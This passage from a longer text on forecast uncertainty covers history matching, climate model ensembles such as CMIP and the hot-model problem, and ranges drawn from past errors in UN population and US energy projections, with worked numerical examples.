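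Suppose the health department counts 700 cases on day 20. It puts the standard deviation of the counting error at 50 cases and that of the model discrepancy at 120, which combine to 130. The formula is fast enough that the department doesn't need an emulator. A growth rate of 0.10 gives 739 cases and an implausibility of 0.3, so the department keeps it. A rate of 0.12 gives 1,102 cases and an implausibility of 3.1, so the department discards it. The remaining rates range from 0.057 to 0.119. If the department had ignored the discrepancy, they would have ranged only from 0.085 to 0.107.

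With a slow model, the modeller repeats this in rounds. New runs in the surviving region make the emulator more accurate there, which reduces the denominator and rules out more settings. The surviving settings are not equally probable, and the method does not estimate their probabilities. Like GLUE, history matching keeps many settings, but its cutoff is based on stated error sizes that others can examine.

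Sometimes no setting fits the data within the allowed errors. This suggests that the model's structure is wrong or that the modeller has underestimated the errors, although the search may have tried too few settings. If the data confine each of five parameters to 5% of its range, a random setting has about a 1 in 3 million chance of falling in the right region, so a million random settings would probably all miss it.

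Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, built a method that checks for both explanations. If no settings survive, it typically tests a hundred times as many before attributing the failure to the model. They applied it to a version of an American atmosphere model with 34 uncertain parameters, using 100 runs and a cutoff of 2. No run matched the global averages of both the heat radiated to space and the effect of clouds on it, and improving one made the other worse.

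Modellers often deal with such conflicts by increasing the tolerated error. Yang and colleagues instead dropped the observations that conflicted most and fitted the rest. Their first round left about 0.3% of the original parameter space, and a later round found settings with smaller typical errors than the standard version of the model on every measure they checked. When they loosened the cutoff to 2.5 and kept more of the doubtful observations, the results for clouds between about 30 and 50 degrees north moved further from the satellite data. They traced this to one rainfall observation from the Southern Ocean. Fitting it had pushed a parameter to a wrong value that made up for a fault elsewhere in the model.

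This is a reason to avoid one loose tolerance for all outputs, but it isn't evidence against estimating a separate discrepancy for each one, which Yang and colleagues did not test. They also assumed, for simplicity, that the satellite data had no error. Dropping an observation keeps the model's fault from distorting the parameter estimates, but the fault remains when the model is used for projections. A range drawn from the surviving runs would not account for it.

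## Comparing different climate models, from 2004

History matching can suggest that a model's equations are wrong, but it can't show what better equations would project. Modellers have to run other models to find that out. Climate scientists do this on a large scale, both by changing the parameters inside one model and by collecting runs from dozens of models. The results differ widely, and scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can turn the differences into probabilities.

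### Two curves for one outbreak

The outbreak model lets cases grow without limit. A common rival is the logistic curve, in which growth slows as the number of cases approaches a ceiling K:

C(t) = K / (1 + (K/100 − 1)·exp(−rt))

With a ceiling of 50,000 cases and the same growth rate of 0.10, the two models give:

| Day | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,009 | 1,935 |
| 60 | 40,300 | 22,400 |
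| 90 | 810,300 | 47,100 |

On day 30 the curves differ by 4%, or 74 cases. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 200 cases by then, so the health department can't tell from its counts which curve is right. By day 90 the curves differ by a factor of 17.

Sampling the growth rate in one model never reveals this. On day 90, the 95% range is 23,800 to 27.6 million cases with the exponential model and 16,100 to 49,900 with the logistic one. The exponential range happens to include 47,100, but none of the exponential runs levels off. No logistic run can exceed 50,000, whatever the growth rate. A department that used only the logistic model would publish a fairly narrow range whose upper end came from the ceiling it had chosen.

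### Changing the parameters of one climate model

Like weather models, climate models use approximate formulas for clouds, and scientists cannot measure many of the parameters in those formulas. To see how much these parameters matter, researchers often compare climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles and stays at that level.

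In 2004 James Murphy and colleagues, mostly at the British Met Office, published an experiment with the Met Office's atmosphere model. Experts chose 29 of its roughly 100 parameters and gave a plausible range for each. The team changed these one at a time, which produced 53 versions including the standard one, and ran each with present-day and doubled carbon dioxide. To save computing time, they used a simplified ocean whose currents could not change. According to openDemocracy, at the start of 2005 this was still the largest published ensemble from a complex climate model.

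Murphy's team then estimated the climate sensitivity for four million random combinations of parameter values, assuming that the effects of changing each parameter could be added together. When they treated all combinations as equally reliable, the median was 2.9 °C and the middle 90% ran from 1.9 to 5.3 °C. When they gave more weight to combinations that reproduced the present climate well, the median rose to 3.5 °C and the range became 2.4 to 5.4 °C. They called their range a lower limit on the uncertainty because every version of the model had the same basic structure.

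In 2005, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*. More than 90,000 volunteers had signed up to run a version of the same model on their home computers. The researchers varied six parameters for clouds and rain, often several at once, with two or three values for each. Each run covered 45 simulated years: 15 to set up the ocean, 15 with present-day carbon dioxide and 15 with twice as much.

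They analysed 2,578 runs. After removing faulty and unstable ones and averaging those that differed only in their starting state, they were left with 414 versions of the model. They also left out six that cooled because of the simplified ocean. The rest had sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were near the standard version's 3.4 °C, but 4.2% were above 8 °C.

A simple formula helps to explain the very high values:

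sensitivity = F / λ

Here F is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 3.7 watts per square metre, and λ is how much more heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. A sensitivity of 3.4 °C corresponds to a λ of 1.09. If one parameter change lowers λ by 0.3, the sensitivity rises to 4.7 °C. If a second change lowers λ by another 0.3, the sensitivity rises to 7.6 °C, whereas adding the two separate increases would give only 6.0 °C.

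Murphy's team had allowed for this by adding up the effects on λ instead of temperature. Stainforth and colleagues found that this shortcut still gave sensitivities that were systematically too low. For more than 20% of their model versions, the error was over two standard errors. Changing one parameter at a time had left out interactions between parameters, as it does in other kinds of model.

The range also depended on which parameters the researchers chose to vary. Without changes to the parameter that controls how rising air in clouds mixes with its surroundings, no version had a climate sensitivity above 8 °C. Comparison with the present climate did not rule out the sensitive versions, because their errors in average temperature, rainfall and other measures were no worse than those of other leading models. For these reasons, Stainforth and colleagues said they could not give an objective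 probability distribution for climate sensitivity.

A later experiment by the same volunteer project, published by Daniel Rowlands and colleagues in 2012, used a full ocean model and simulated the past as well as the future. Its model versions projected between 1.1 and 4.2 °C of warming by about 2050, compared with 1961–1990. Those that reproduced the warming of the previous 50 years projected 1.4 to 3 °C. Comparing the versions with past warming narrowed the range because it tested their response to rising greenhouse gases, which a model can get wrong even if it matches today's average climate.

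### The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project

Scientists compare models from different institutes to see how differences in structure affect the results. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995, modelling centres run the same experiments with the same inputs. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*, expect more than 30 centres to contribute to the current, seventh phase.

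CMIP requires every centre to run a core set of experiments. In one, the model runs under the conditions of 1850, before most industrial emissions. In another, carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. In a third, it rises by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. The centres also simulate the climate since 1850, so anyone can compare the results with observations. They then run a set of emissions scenarios and publish the output in a common format. When two models receive the same emissions but project different warming, the difference must come from the models or from chance fluctuations in the simulated climate.

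### Splitting the spread into three parts

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much of the spread in CMIP's third phase came from each source. They used 15 models, each run under three emissions scenarios, which gave 45 temperature curves.

They fitted a smooth line to each curve. The wiggles around the line represent internal variability, the natural fluctuations that would occur even without human influence. They then divided the total variance at time t into three parts:

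total variance = V + M(t) + S(t)

V is the variance of the wiggles, averaged over the models. M(t) is the variance among the models' smooth lines within a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. S(t) is the variance among the scenarios after averaging over the models.

For example, suppose one model projects 1.5 °C of warming by the 2090s with low emissions and 3 °C with high emissions, while another projects 2.5 and 5 °C. The variance between the models is 0.25 with low emissions and 1 with high, so M is 0.625. The averages for the two scenarios are 2 and 4 °C, so S is 1. In the CMIP models, ten-year averages of global temperature fluctuated naturally with a standard deviation of about 0.05 °C, so V is 0.0025. The scenarios therefore account for 61% of the variance, the models for 38% and internal variability for 0.2%.

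In the real ensemble, each source's share of the uncertainty depended on how far ahead the projection went. For regional temperatures in the first decade, internal variability accounted for 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most places. By the fourth decade, differences between models dominated almost everywhere and made up more than 70% of the variance near the poles. The choice of scenario hardly affected temperatures in the first 30 years, but by the ninth decade it mattered most over much of the world, though differences between models still mattered more at high latitudes.

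Rainfall fluctuates more than temperature. Hawkins and Sutton (2011), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change*, found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere in the first decade, and in many regions until the third. A more accurate climate model would therefore do little to help a planner predict rainfall over the next ten years.

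Uncertainty in global temperature, relative to the expected warming, was smallest for projections about 40 years ahead. By then the warming was much larger than the natural fluctuations, but temperatures under the different scenarios had not yet diverged much. For the British Isles, relative uncertainty was smallest about 65 years ahead.

Hawkins and Sutton concluded that most of the uncertainty for the next few decades came from the models and internal variability, and that better science could reduce it. They warned that they had measured how far the models differed from each other, not how far they were from the truth, and that each of their three estimates was probably a lower limit. The share of uncertainty attributed to scenarios also depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, and nobody had assigned probabilities to the three used here.

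### Why the spread is not a probability range

A pollster can attach a margin of error to a survey because the respondents are a random sample of a known population, but climate models are not a random sample. CMIP's ensemble contains the models that institutes had the money and staff to build, and Hawkins and Sutton used the 15 with data for all three scenarios. In the outbreak example, if three teams used the exponential model and one used the logistic, three-quarters of the curves would rise forever, but that would not make endless growth 75% likely.

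The models are not independent either. Norway's NorESM is built on an American model, CESM, and Australia's ACCESS uses the Met Office's atmosphere model. Institutes that write their own code still read the same research and use similar approximations, so they can make the same mistakes.

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C, and half of the variance comes from errors that all the models share. The models then differ from each other with a standard deviation of only 0.71 °C. An analyst who treated 30 of them as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.13 °C for their average. But averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, so the actual standard error is 0.72 °C, about the same as for the average of two independent models.

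Models can also share errors through their inputs. In February 2026, CMIP (2026) told modelling centres that the ozone data for the seventh phase contained an error, and recommended that they repeat their simulations of the past if possible. The corrected data contained about 10% more ozone. In April, CMIP replaced the emissions files for two scenarios because the files set emissions from burning vegetation to zero. An unnoticed error of this kind would affect every model that used the file, and comparing the models would not reveal it.

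In other cases the design of the experiment makes the spread too narrow. Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that earlier phases of CMIP gave every model the same future concentrations of carbon dioxide. The models' range of warming therefore left out the uncertainty in how much of the emitted gas stays in the air, which depends on how forests, soils and oceans respond to warming. In the seventh phase, models that can simulate the carbon cycle receive carbon dioxide emissions instead and calculate the concentrations. This could widen the range even if other parts of the models have improved.

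### Hot models and the end of equal weights

For years the IPCC mostly gave each model the same weight, a practice that critics call model democracy. It took the average of the models as its best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) says this worked reasonably well because the models' range of sensitivities happened to agree with other evidence.

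In the sixth phase it no longer did. Of the new models, 18% had a sensitivity above 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the fifth phase. The increase came largely from how these models simulate clouds. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the average of the sixth-phase models warms about 25% faster than the real world did over the past 55 years. The hottest models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age also had trouble simulating its climate.

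The IPCC, meanwhile, had evidence for a narrower range from a 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood, which combined records of past climates, measurements of recent warming and studies of physical processes such as cloud formation. In its 2021 report, the IPCC put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.5 to 4 °C, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. Presenting the raw average of the models as its best estimate would have contradicted that assessment.

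Instead, the IPCC produced an estimate it called assessed warming. It averaged three studies that had adjusted the models' projections to fit past temperatures, and combined the result with an emulator tuned to its own estimate of climate sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, this gave 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming by 2100 than the raw average. In Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, Zeke Hausfather, who co-wrote the Nature comment, said the IPCC "sort of killed model democracy", the practice of giving every model equal weight.

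There are many ways to weight models. Hawkins and Sutton had already given less weight to models that warmed too much or too little up to 2000, though this hardly changed their results. In 2017 Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a formula that also allows for similar models:

wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance of model i from the observations, so the numerator gives more weight to accurate models. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. If two models are identical and unlike the rest, each gets half the weight it would have had alone.

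The analyst has to choose σ_D and σ_S, and the choice can change the weights a great deal. Suppose one model is at distance 1 from the observations and another at distance 2. With σ_D at 1, the first model gets 20 times the weight of the second. With σ_D at 3, it gets only 1.4 times as much, which is close to model democracy.

The IPCC's adjustment covered only global average temperature and sea level. Researchers who study floods or crops need daily weather for particular places, so they still had to use the models directly. *Climate simulations* (2022), the comment in Nature, urged them to follow the IPCC's example and take other evidence into account. Carbon Brief describes a simple way to do so, which is to drop every model whose transient climate response falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This response is the warming in a model when carbon dioxide has doubled after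 rising by 1% a year. The method removes 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely matches assessed warming.

This is a sensible way to get a central estimate, but the spread of the remaining models is not a full uncertainty range. By the IPCC's definition, there may be up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside the filter's limits. The comment recommends keeping the hot models for studies of unlikely but severe warming.

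Researchers can also ask what happens when the world is 2 °C warmer, whenever that may be. They can then use every model, taking results from the years in which each one reaches that level of warming. Someone still has to estimate when the real world will reach it, but this approach separates uncertainty about the speed of warming from uncertainty about its effects.

### The seventh phase in 2026

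The first model runs for the seventh phase took place in spring 2026, according to Hausfather. CMIP had planned to open its data system to the new results on 11 May, but the system was not ready until 4 June. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026), a notice from a European climate-modelling project, describes a seminar in November on results from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit.

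While the new runs were under way, Hausfather estimated the warming with a simple climate model called FaIR. He used 841 sets of parameters that fit past warming, the heat taken up by the oceans and the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity. If countries keep their 2025 policies, his median estimate for 2100 is 2.9 °C of warming above 1850–1900, with a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9 °C. These figures already include the IPCC's judgement about which sensitivities are plausible, so they cannot be used to check whether the new generation of complex models projects too much warming.

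The IPCC plans to use the new results in its next assessment, but governments have not agreed when it should appear. Carbon Brief's *IPCC Archives* lists reports of an April 2026 deadlock over the timetable and an October meeting that ended in "profound disappointment". Dingley and colleagues say that the moving deadline makes it hard for the modelling centres to plan.

### Whether an ensemble can give probabilities

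Stainforth and several co-authors argued in 2007 that an ensemble gives only a lower bound on the uncertainty. If credible models project from 2 to 5 °C of warming, planners cannot dismiss any value in that range, but values outside it may also be possible. They argued that weighting the models doesn't solve this, because all of them differ from the real climate in important ways and nobody can check century-long projections against outcomes.

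In 2011 the philosopher Wendy Parker argued that agreement among climate models is strong evidence only if there is good reason to think that at least one of them is right on the point in question, or that the models would be unlikely to agree if they were wrong. She found that climate scientists had not generally shown either.

In 2014 the philosopher Roman Frigg and colleagues used an imaginary fish pond to show what a small structural error can do. Let ρ be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let u = ρ(1 − ρ). The forecaster's equation and the true one are:

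model: next ρ = 4u

truth: next ρ = 3.92u + 0.32u²

The model's equation and the true one differ by at most 0.005 in any single step. When both start from exactly 0.3, the model gives 0.994 after three steps and the true value is 0.993. After ten steps, the model gives 0.04 and the true value is 0.35. An ensemble of slightly different starting states would also give wrong probabilities, because every member would follow the wrong equation.

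Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that such examples do not undermine climate projections in general. The pond example follows the exact path of a chaotic system, whereas projections for 2100 are averages over decades, which a small error in the equations doesn't necessarily change much. This answers the fish pond example well, but it doesn't remove the problem of large errors that all the models share.

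Despite these doubts, UKCP09 (2010), the British government's climate projections, gave planners probabilities. The team chose its method after discussions with the statistician Jonathan Rougier. They varied the parameters of a Met Office model and added a discrepancy term, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation. To estimate the discrepancy, they treated each of several other institutes' models as if it were the real world, and measured how far the best-matching version of the Met Office model was from it.

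Frigg, Stainforth and the statistician Leonard Smith objected in 2013 that this method leaves out errors common to all the models. Suppose it gives the discrepancy a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, but the models also share an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. The total standard deviation should then be 0.86 °C, but comparing the models with one another cannot reveal the shared error.

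Rougier and other Bayesian statisticians accept that nobody can calculate the shared error from the models. But they argue that leaving it out is also a judgement, as Goldstein and colleagues do about discrepancy. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs some idea of how likely different sea levels are. If scientists offer only a set of curves, the engineer may well treat their spread as the probability range. Collins, Chandler and colleagues argue in *Quantifying future climate change* that explicit estimates of uncertainty also give scientists a benchmark for measuring progress. They add that scientists should say where they cannot provide numbers.

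The IPCC made a rough judgement of this kind in 2013. It took the range that contained 90% of the models' projections for the end of the century and called it only "likely". If the errors follow a bell curve, this allows for a true standard deviation up to 1.7 times that of the models' projections. The factor was not precise, but readers could see that the IPCC was less confident in the range than if it had relied on the models alone.

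The Bayesian reply is a convincing argument against leaving out structural error. A health department that publishes only the logistic range has in effect given unlimited growth a probability of zero, and it would do better to say so and defend it. But an estimate of structural error can still be wrong. *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation*, a working paper based on a very large climate ensemble, criticises existing methods for exploring model error too little and for linking model spread to real-world probabilities in ad hoc ways.

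How much this matters depends on the quantity being projected. Stainforth and his co-authors accepted in 2007 that simpler methods gave consistent results for global average temperature, which supported the estimated distributions, but they considered the question open for almost everything else, including local rainfall. The hot models later made the raw ensemble too wide at one end, and the IPCC could correct this because it had evidence on global warming from outside the models. A planner estimating the heaviest hour of rain in one city in 2080 has much less outside evidence.

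## Ranges drawn from past errors in population and energy forecasts

A reader who has only a published curve can estimate its uncertainty by measuring how far off the same organisation's old forecasts were. This doesn't require running the models, unlike sampling parameters, estimating discrepancy or comparing models. Statisticians call a range built from past forecast errors an empirical prediction interval. It reflects everything that made the old forecasts wrong, including bad equations and unexpected policies. Its weakness is that it assumes future errors will resemble past ones.

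### How the method works

W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman published the method in 1971. The US National Hurricane Center later used it to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around the expected path of a storm.

Here is an example with invented figures. A school district forecasts its number of pupils every year, and now expects 2,000 pupils in five years' time. It has eight older five-year forecasts that it can compare with what happened. Each error is the forecast divided by the actual number, minus 1, so a positive error means the forecast was too high:

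+8%, +3%, −2%, +5%, −6%, +1%, −4%, +3%

If the new forecast is also 8% too high, the district will have 2,000/1.08, or 1,852 pupils. If it is 6% too low, there will be 2,128. These two numbers form the simplest range. But if the next error comes from the same distribution as the first eight, it has a 2-in-9 chance of being larger or smaller than all of them, so the range has only about a 78% chance of containing the actual number of pupils.

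For a 95% range, the district can fit a bell curve to the errors. Their standard deviation is 4.7%, which gives a range of about 1,830 to 2,200 pupils. The district then repeats the calculation for each number of years ahead. If the errors in its one-year forecasts had a standard deviation of 1.3%, a forecast of 1,900 pupils for next year would have a range of about 1,850 to 1,950.

The median of the eight errors is +2%, so the old forecasts tended to be too high. The district could correct for this by lowering its forecast to 1,961, but that would help only if the tendency continues. Eight errors from consecutive years also contain less information than eight independent errors would, because one unexpected baby boom can make several forecasts in a row wrong.

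### The United Nations' high and low variants

The United Nations (UN) projects the population of every country by moving each age group forward in time, subtracting deaths and adding births and migrants. Most people quote the UN's medium variant. In recent revisions, the high variant assumes that women in every country have, on average, half a child more than in the medium variant, and the low variant assumes half a child fewer.

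The UN's high and low variants put fertility half a child per woman above or below its main projection. Half a child is a convenient round number, and the UN attaches no probability to it. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) argues that nobody could attach a consistent one, because the variants assume that fertility differs from the main projection in the same direction in all countries and all years, whereas errors in different countries partly cancel.

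Suppose the world had 100 countries of equal size, each with a 95% range of 20% either way. If their errors were independent, the range for the world would be 2% either way. If they were perfectly correlated, as the variants assume, it would be 20%. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of countries, it would be 6.6%.

To find out how wide the ranges should be, the National Research Council's panel measured the errors in four UN forecasts from 1973 to 1994. It fitted a statistical model to the errors in population growth rates, let them accumulate over time, and simulated 10,000 possible futures. The table compares the results with the UN's variants for projections 50 years ahead. Each width is the distance from the bottom of the range to the top, as a percentage of the central projection.

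| | UN low to high variant | 95% range from past errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 large countries | 31% | 73% |
| Median of 10 regions | 32% | 45% |
| World | 32% | 22% |

The UN's variants were therefore much too narrow for a typical country and too wide for the world. In past projections of 20 years or more, the interval between the variants contained a region's actual population only about 40% of the time, while for the world it almost always contained the actual population in projections of 15 years or more.

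High and low variants can also give a reasonable range for one quantity and a misleading one for another. In the US Census Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, the highest and lowest series put the working-age population 26% above or below the middle series, and the elderly population 27% above or below it. But both groups rose or fell together, so the ratio between them, which pension planners need, varied by only 3% and would have seemed almost certain.

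### Checking the range for 2010

The panel's final 95% range for the world's population in 2010 ran from 6.58 to 7.01 billion, with a median of 6.79 billion. The UN now estimates that the 2010 population was about 7.0 billion, at the top of that range.

The outcome was inside or close to the range partly because of a judgement the National Research Council made about the correlation between errors in different regions. It first assumed that these errors were independent, which gave an upper limit of 6.96 billion. It then assumed a correlation of 0.1, which widened its ranges by 25 to 30%, although the data could not distinguish 0.1 from zero.

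About half of the forecast error came from the estimate of the starting population. The UN has since raised its estimate for 2000 by roughly 100 million people, or well over 1%, whereas the panel had allowed for a data error with a standard deviation of 0.33%.

The National Research Council noted that all the earlier projections it reviewed for 2000 had been too high. The projection for 2010 turned out too low, so correcting it for past bias would have made it worse. Over longer periods, the UN's record on world population is good. According to Our World in Data, most of its past projections were within 1 to 2% of later estimates, and none was off by more than 5%.

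### The UN's probabilistic projections

The UN began to replace round numbers with probabilities in the 2010s. The statistician Adrian Raftery and colleagues, some of them at the UN, published the method in 2012. The UN issued its first official probabilistic projections in 2014 and kept the high and low variants alongside them.

The method does not use the errors of old forecasts. It uses past changes in fertility and life expectancy, and how irregular those changes were. While a country's fertility is falling from a high level, the model for the next period is:

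next f = f − d(f) + e

Here f is the average number of children per woman, d(f) is the expected fall at that level, and e is a random departure. Fertility usually falls fastest in the middle of the decline. Each country has its own curve d, but the model treats these curves as variations on a common pattern. It can therefore use data from countries further along in the decline to estimate the curve for a country whose fertility has only started to fall.

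After the decline has ended, fertility moves towards a long-term average μ:

next f = μ + ρ(f − μ) + e

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly fertility returns to the average, μ. If μ is 1.8, ρ is 0.9 and fertility is now 1.2, the expected next value is 1.26. The model estimates μ for each country, again drawing on other countries' experience.

The UN models life expectancy in a similar way, with gains that depend on the level already reached, plus a random term. It gets its range by repeatedly sampling the uncertain parameters and random terms and calculating every country's population each time.

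In the UN's 2022 revision, the medium projection for 2100 was 10.4 billion people. The low and high variants were 7.0 and 14.8 billion. The 95% range, from 8.9 to 12.4 billion, was less than half as wide as the gap between them. For single countries, though, Raftery and colleagues found in 2012 that the variants understated the uncertainty where fertility was high and overstated it in countries, mostly in Europe, where fertility had begun to recover.

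The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) lowered the projection for 2100 to 10.2 billion, after a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The revision also includes probabilistic projections of migration for the first time. Migration matters for single countries but not for the world total, since one country's emigrants are another's immigrants.

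### American energy outlooks

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has published a long-term energy outlook almost every year since the early 1980s. Each has a main projection, long called the Reference case, and several alternatives with different assumptions about, for example, economic growth or oil supplies. Users often treat the main projection as a forecast, although it assumes that current laws stay in force.

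In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) compared projections of 18 quantities in the EIA's outlooks from 1982 to 2016 with the actual values. They built ranges in four ways, using data up to 2002, and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009 because the EIA had updated its main projection that year but not the alternatives. They scored the ranges with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters also use.

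| Range placed around the main projection | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Past errors, unadjusted | 2 |
| Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Bell curve with the standard deviation of past errors | 9 |
| Bell curve based on past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |

The simple bell curve did best because it leaves out details of the past errors that did not recur. Unadjusted errors did worst because they carry over past bias. For 16 of the 18 quantities, correcting the EIA's projection for bias made it less accurate.

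The bell curve also scored significantly better than the EIA's alternative cases for all 18 quantities. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the highest and lowest cases. Kaack and colleagues point out that the EIA never intended the cases to contain a particular share of the actual values. Most change one assumption at a time, so they differ less from the main projection than they would if they changed several together.

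The errors vary greatly by quantity. For projections five years ahead, the standard deviation was 4.4% for electricity sales and 13.6% for domestic oil production. Prices were much harder to predict. Kaack and colleagues measured price errors on a logarithmic scale, where the standard deviation for oil ten years ahead was 0.965. If the EIA projected a price of $80 a barrel, the 95% range would run from about $12 to $530. That range is too wide to help an investor much, but it is a good reason not to base a business plan on the $80 projection.

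These results show that past errors gave better ranges than the alternative cases, which are a low standard for comparison. They do not show that a 95% range would have contained 95% of outcomes. The test had at most 11 outlooks for each horizon and only five for the longest horizon used in the ranking. Errors in neighbouring years were also often similar.

Kaack and colleagues recommended that the EIA publish the standard deviations of its errors. The agency's current outlook, *Annual Energy Outlook* (2026), still has no probability ranges. It presents 11 cases, and the EIA warns that the main one "should not be regarded as the most likely". Readers can calculate ranges themselves using a data file the agency now publishes, which contains selected projections from most cases since 2005.

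### When the record is long

Forecasters who issue a new forecast every day soon collect enough errors to check and correct their ranges. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests this on forecasts of renewable electricity. For the Texas grid, the original ranges were meant to contain 90% of outcomes but contained only 48%.

The remedy, conformal prediction, is closely related to the empirical interval. The forecaster measures how far past outcomes fell outside the stated ranges, then widens new ranges by an amount that would have covered 90% of the past cases. One standard version raised coverage in Texas to 90.1%, with ranges 2.3 times as wide. Another version, meant to adapt as conditions change, reached only 73%.

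Empirical ranges can contain fewer outcomes than intended, even with plenty of data and in fairly calm years. *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tested two kinds of empirical range on deaths in 23 countries from 2016 to 2018. The 95% ranges contained 91% of outcomes with one method and 86% with the other. Those from a conventional statistical model contained 93% over the whole year, but only 85% in winter, when flu makes deaths harder to predict.

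### Breaks in trend

Past errors are a good guide to future ones only if the process that produces them stays much the same, a condition statisticians call stationarity. Kaack and colleagues cite Lee and Scholtes's *Empirical prediction intervals revisited* (2013) for this requirement, but doubt that energy forecasts meet it, because technology, regulations and the EIA's own model all change.

One surprise can cause errors in several quantities at once, and each error can keep the same direction for years. From about 2008, American companies learned to extract natural gas from shale much more cheaply. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) reports that gas production grew faster than in nearly all the agency's projections, and in some years exceeded even the case that assumed unusually large supplies and rapid technical progress. Cheap gas then displaced coal, whose use fell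 faster than projected. Wind and solar power also grew faster than expected, partly because their costs fell and Congress kept extending tax credits that the main projection assumed would expire.

In Kaack and colleagues' test, the best forecast of electricity sales assumed they would stay at their latest level, because demand had stopped growing. But demand has since risen by 2.1% a year for five years, after 15 nearly flat ones, according to an extract from the 2026 outlook in REGlobal. A forecast of no growth would have been about 10% too low by the end of those five years, more than twice the standard deviation of the EIA's past errors in forecasts five years ahead.

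A break can also make later ranges too wide. The National Research Council's 50-year range for the Middle East reached more than three times the central projection because the record included the war over Kuwait and sudden movements of migrant workers. Its ranges for North America and Western Europe may have been too narrow because the period it studied was unusually calm there. Kaack and colleagues tried to solve this problem by giving more weight to the past errors that seemed most relevant, but this rarely helped.

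The UN's probabilistic model has the same weakness, although it doesn't use forecast errors. Its assumption that very low fertility will recover comes from countries where it did. In the early 2010s, South Korean women had about 1.2 children on average, and the UN projected a slow recovery. By 2023 the figure had fallen to about 0.7.

If such declines continue elsewhere, the ranges for 2100 could prove badly wrong. In a paper published in August 2026, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague project that the world's population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, about three decades earlier than the UN expects. The Chinese outlet Red Star News describes the paper in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They find that fertility is still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting recovery in any of them. A fall of just over 1%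 from that peak would put the population below the UN's 2022 range for 2100. This projection also extends a trend, so it could be wrong if fertility recovers, just as the UN's projection was wrong when fertility in South Korea kept falling.

### Expert judgement where the record is short

A new technology or a newly independent country has no long record of past forecasts. An analyst can instead apply a simple rule, such as "no change", from each year in the historical data and measure how wrong it would have been. The fourth method in the energy study works this way. The resulting errors may be too large, because real forecasters should do better than a simple rule. The National Research Council found that assuming constant growth would have given errors about a third larger than those of actual projections for countries, but nine times larger for the world.

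The other substitute is to ask experts. In the 1990s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, asked a group of experts for high and low values of future fertility, mortality and migration in 13 regions. Each pair was meant to cover about 90% of possible cases. A computer drew random values on this basis, and the resulting projections gave a 95% range of 8.1 to 11.9 billion people in 2050, which is 30% wider than the range the National Research Council derived from past errors.

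Experts can consider things that have never happened, such as a new contraceptive or an epidemic that is only beginning. But the National Research Council objected that experts are often overconfident, and that it may be unclear what they have been asked. For example, a range for fertility in a single year should be wider than one for its average over 50 years, because high and low years partly cancel. For the United States, the range for the long-term average is only about 60% as wide as the single-year range. If an expert has one of these in mind and the analyst assumes the other, the range will be too wide or too narrow.

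Analysts can test experts for overconfidence by first asking them questions whose answers the analysts know but the experts don't. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities and only four contain the true value. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the questions were independent, the chance of four or fewer doing so would be about 1 in 7,000. The analyst can then give this expert less weight or widen the ranges. The test is useful only if the expert is about as overconfident about the future as about the test questions.

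Expert ranges are harder to compare with other methods after the fact. Kaack and colleagues left them out of their study because nobody can reconstruct what a group of experts would have said in, say, 1995. Organisations that use expert judgement therefore need to record the ranges when they make them.

Ranges drawn from past errors also depend on judgement, because someone has to decide whether the past is still relevant. The Bank of England, for example, uses judgement to adjust the spread of its past errors when it draws fan charts for inflation. The National Research Council left this decision partly to its readers. Those who thought forecasting had become easier could be 95% confident that a 50-year projection of the world's population would be off by no more than about 15%, while those who thought it had become harder should allow for 20%.

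## Scenarios published without probabilities, from 2000

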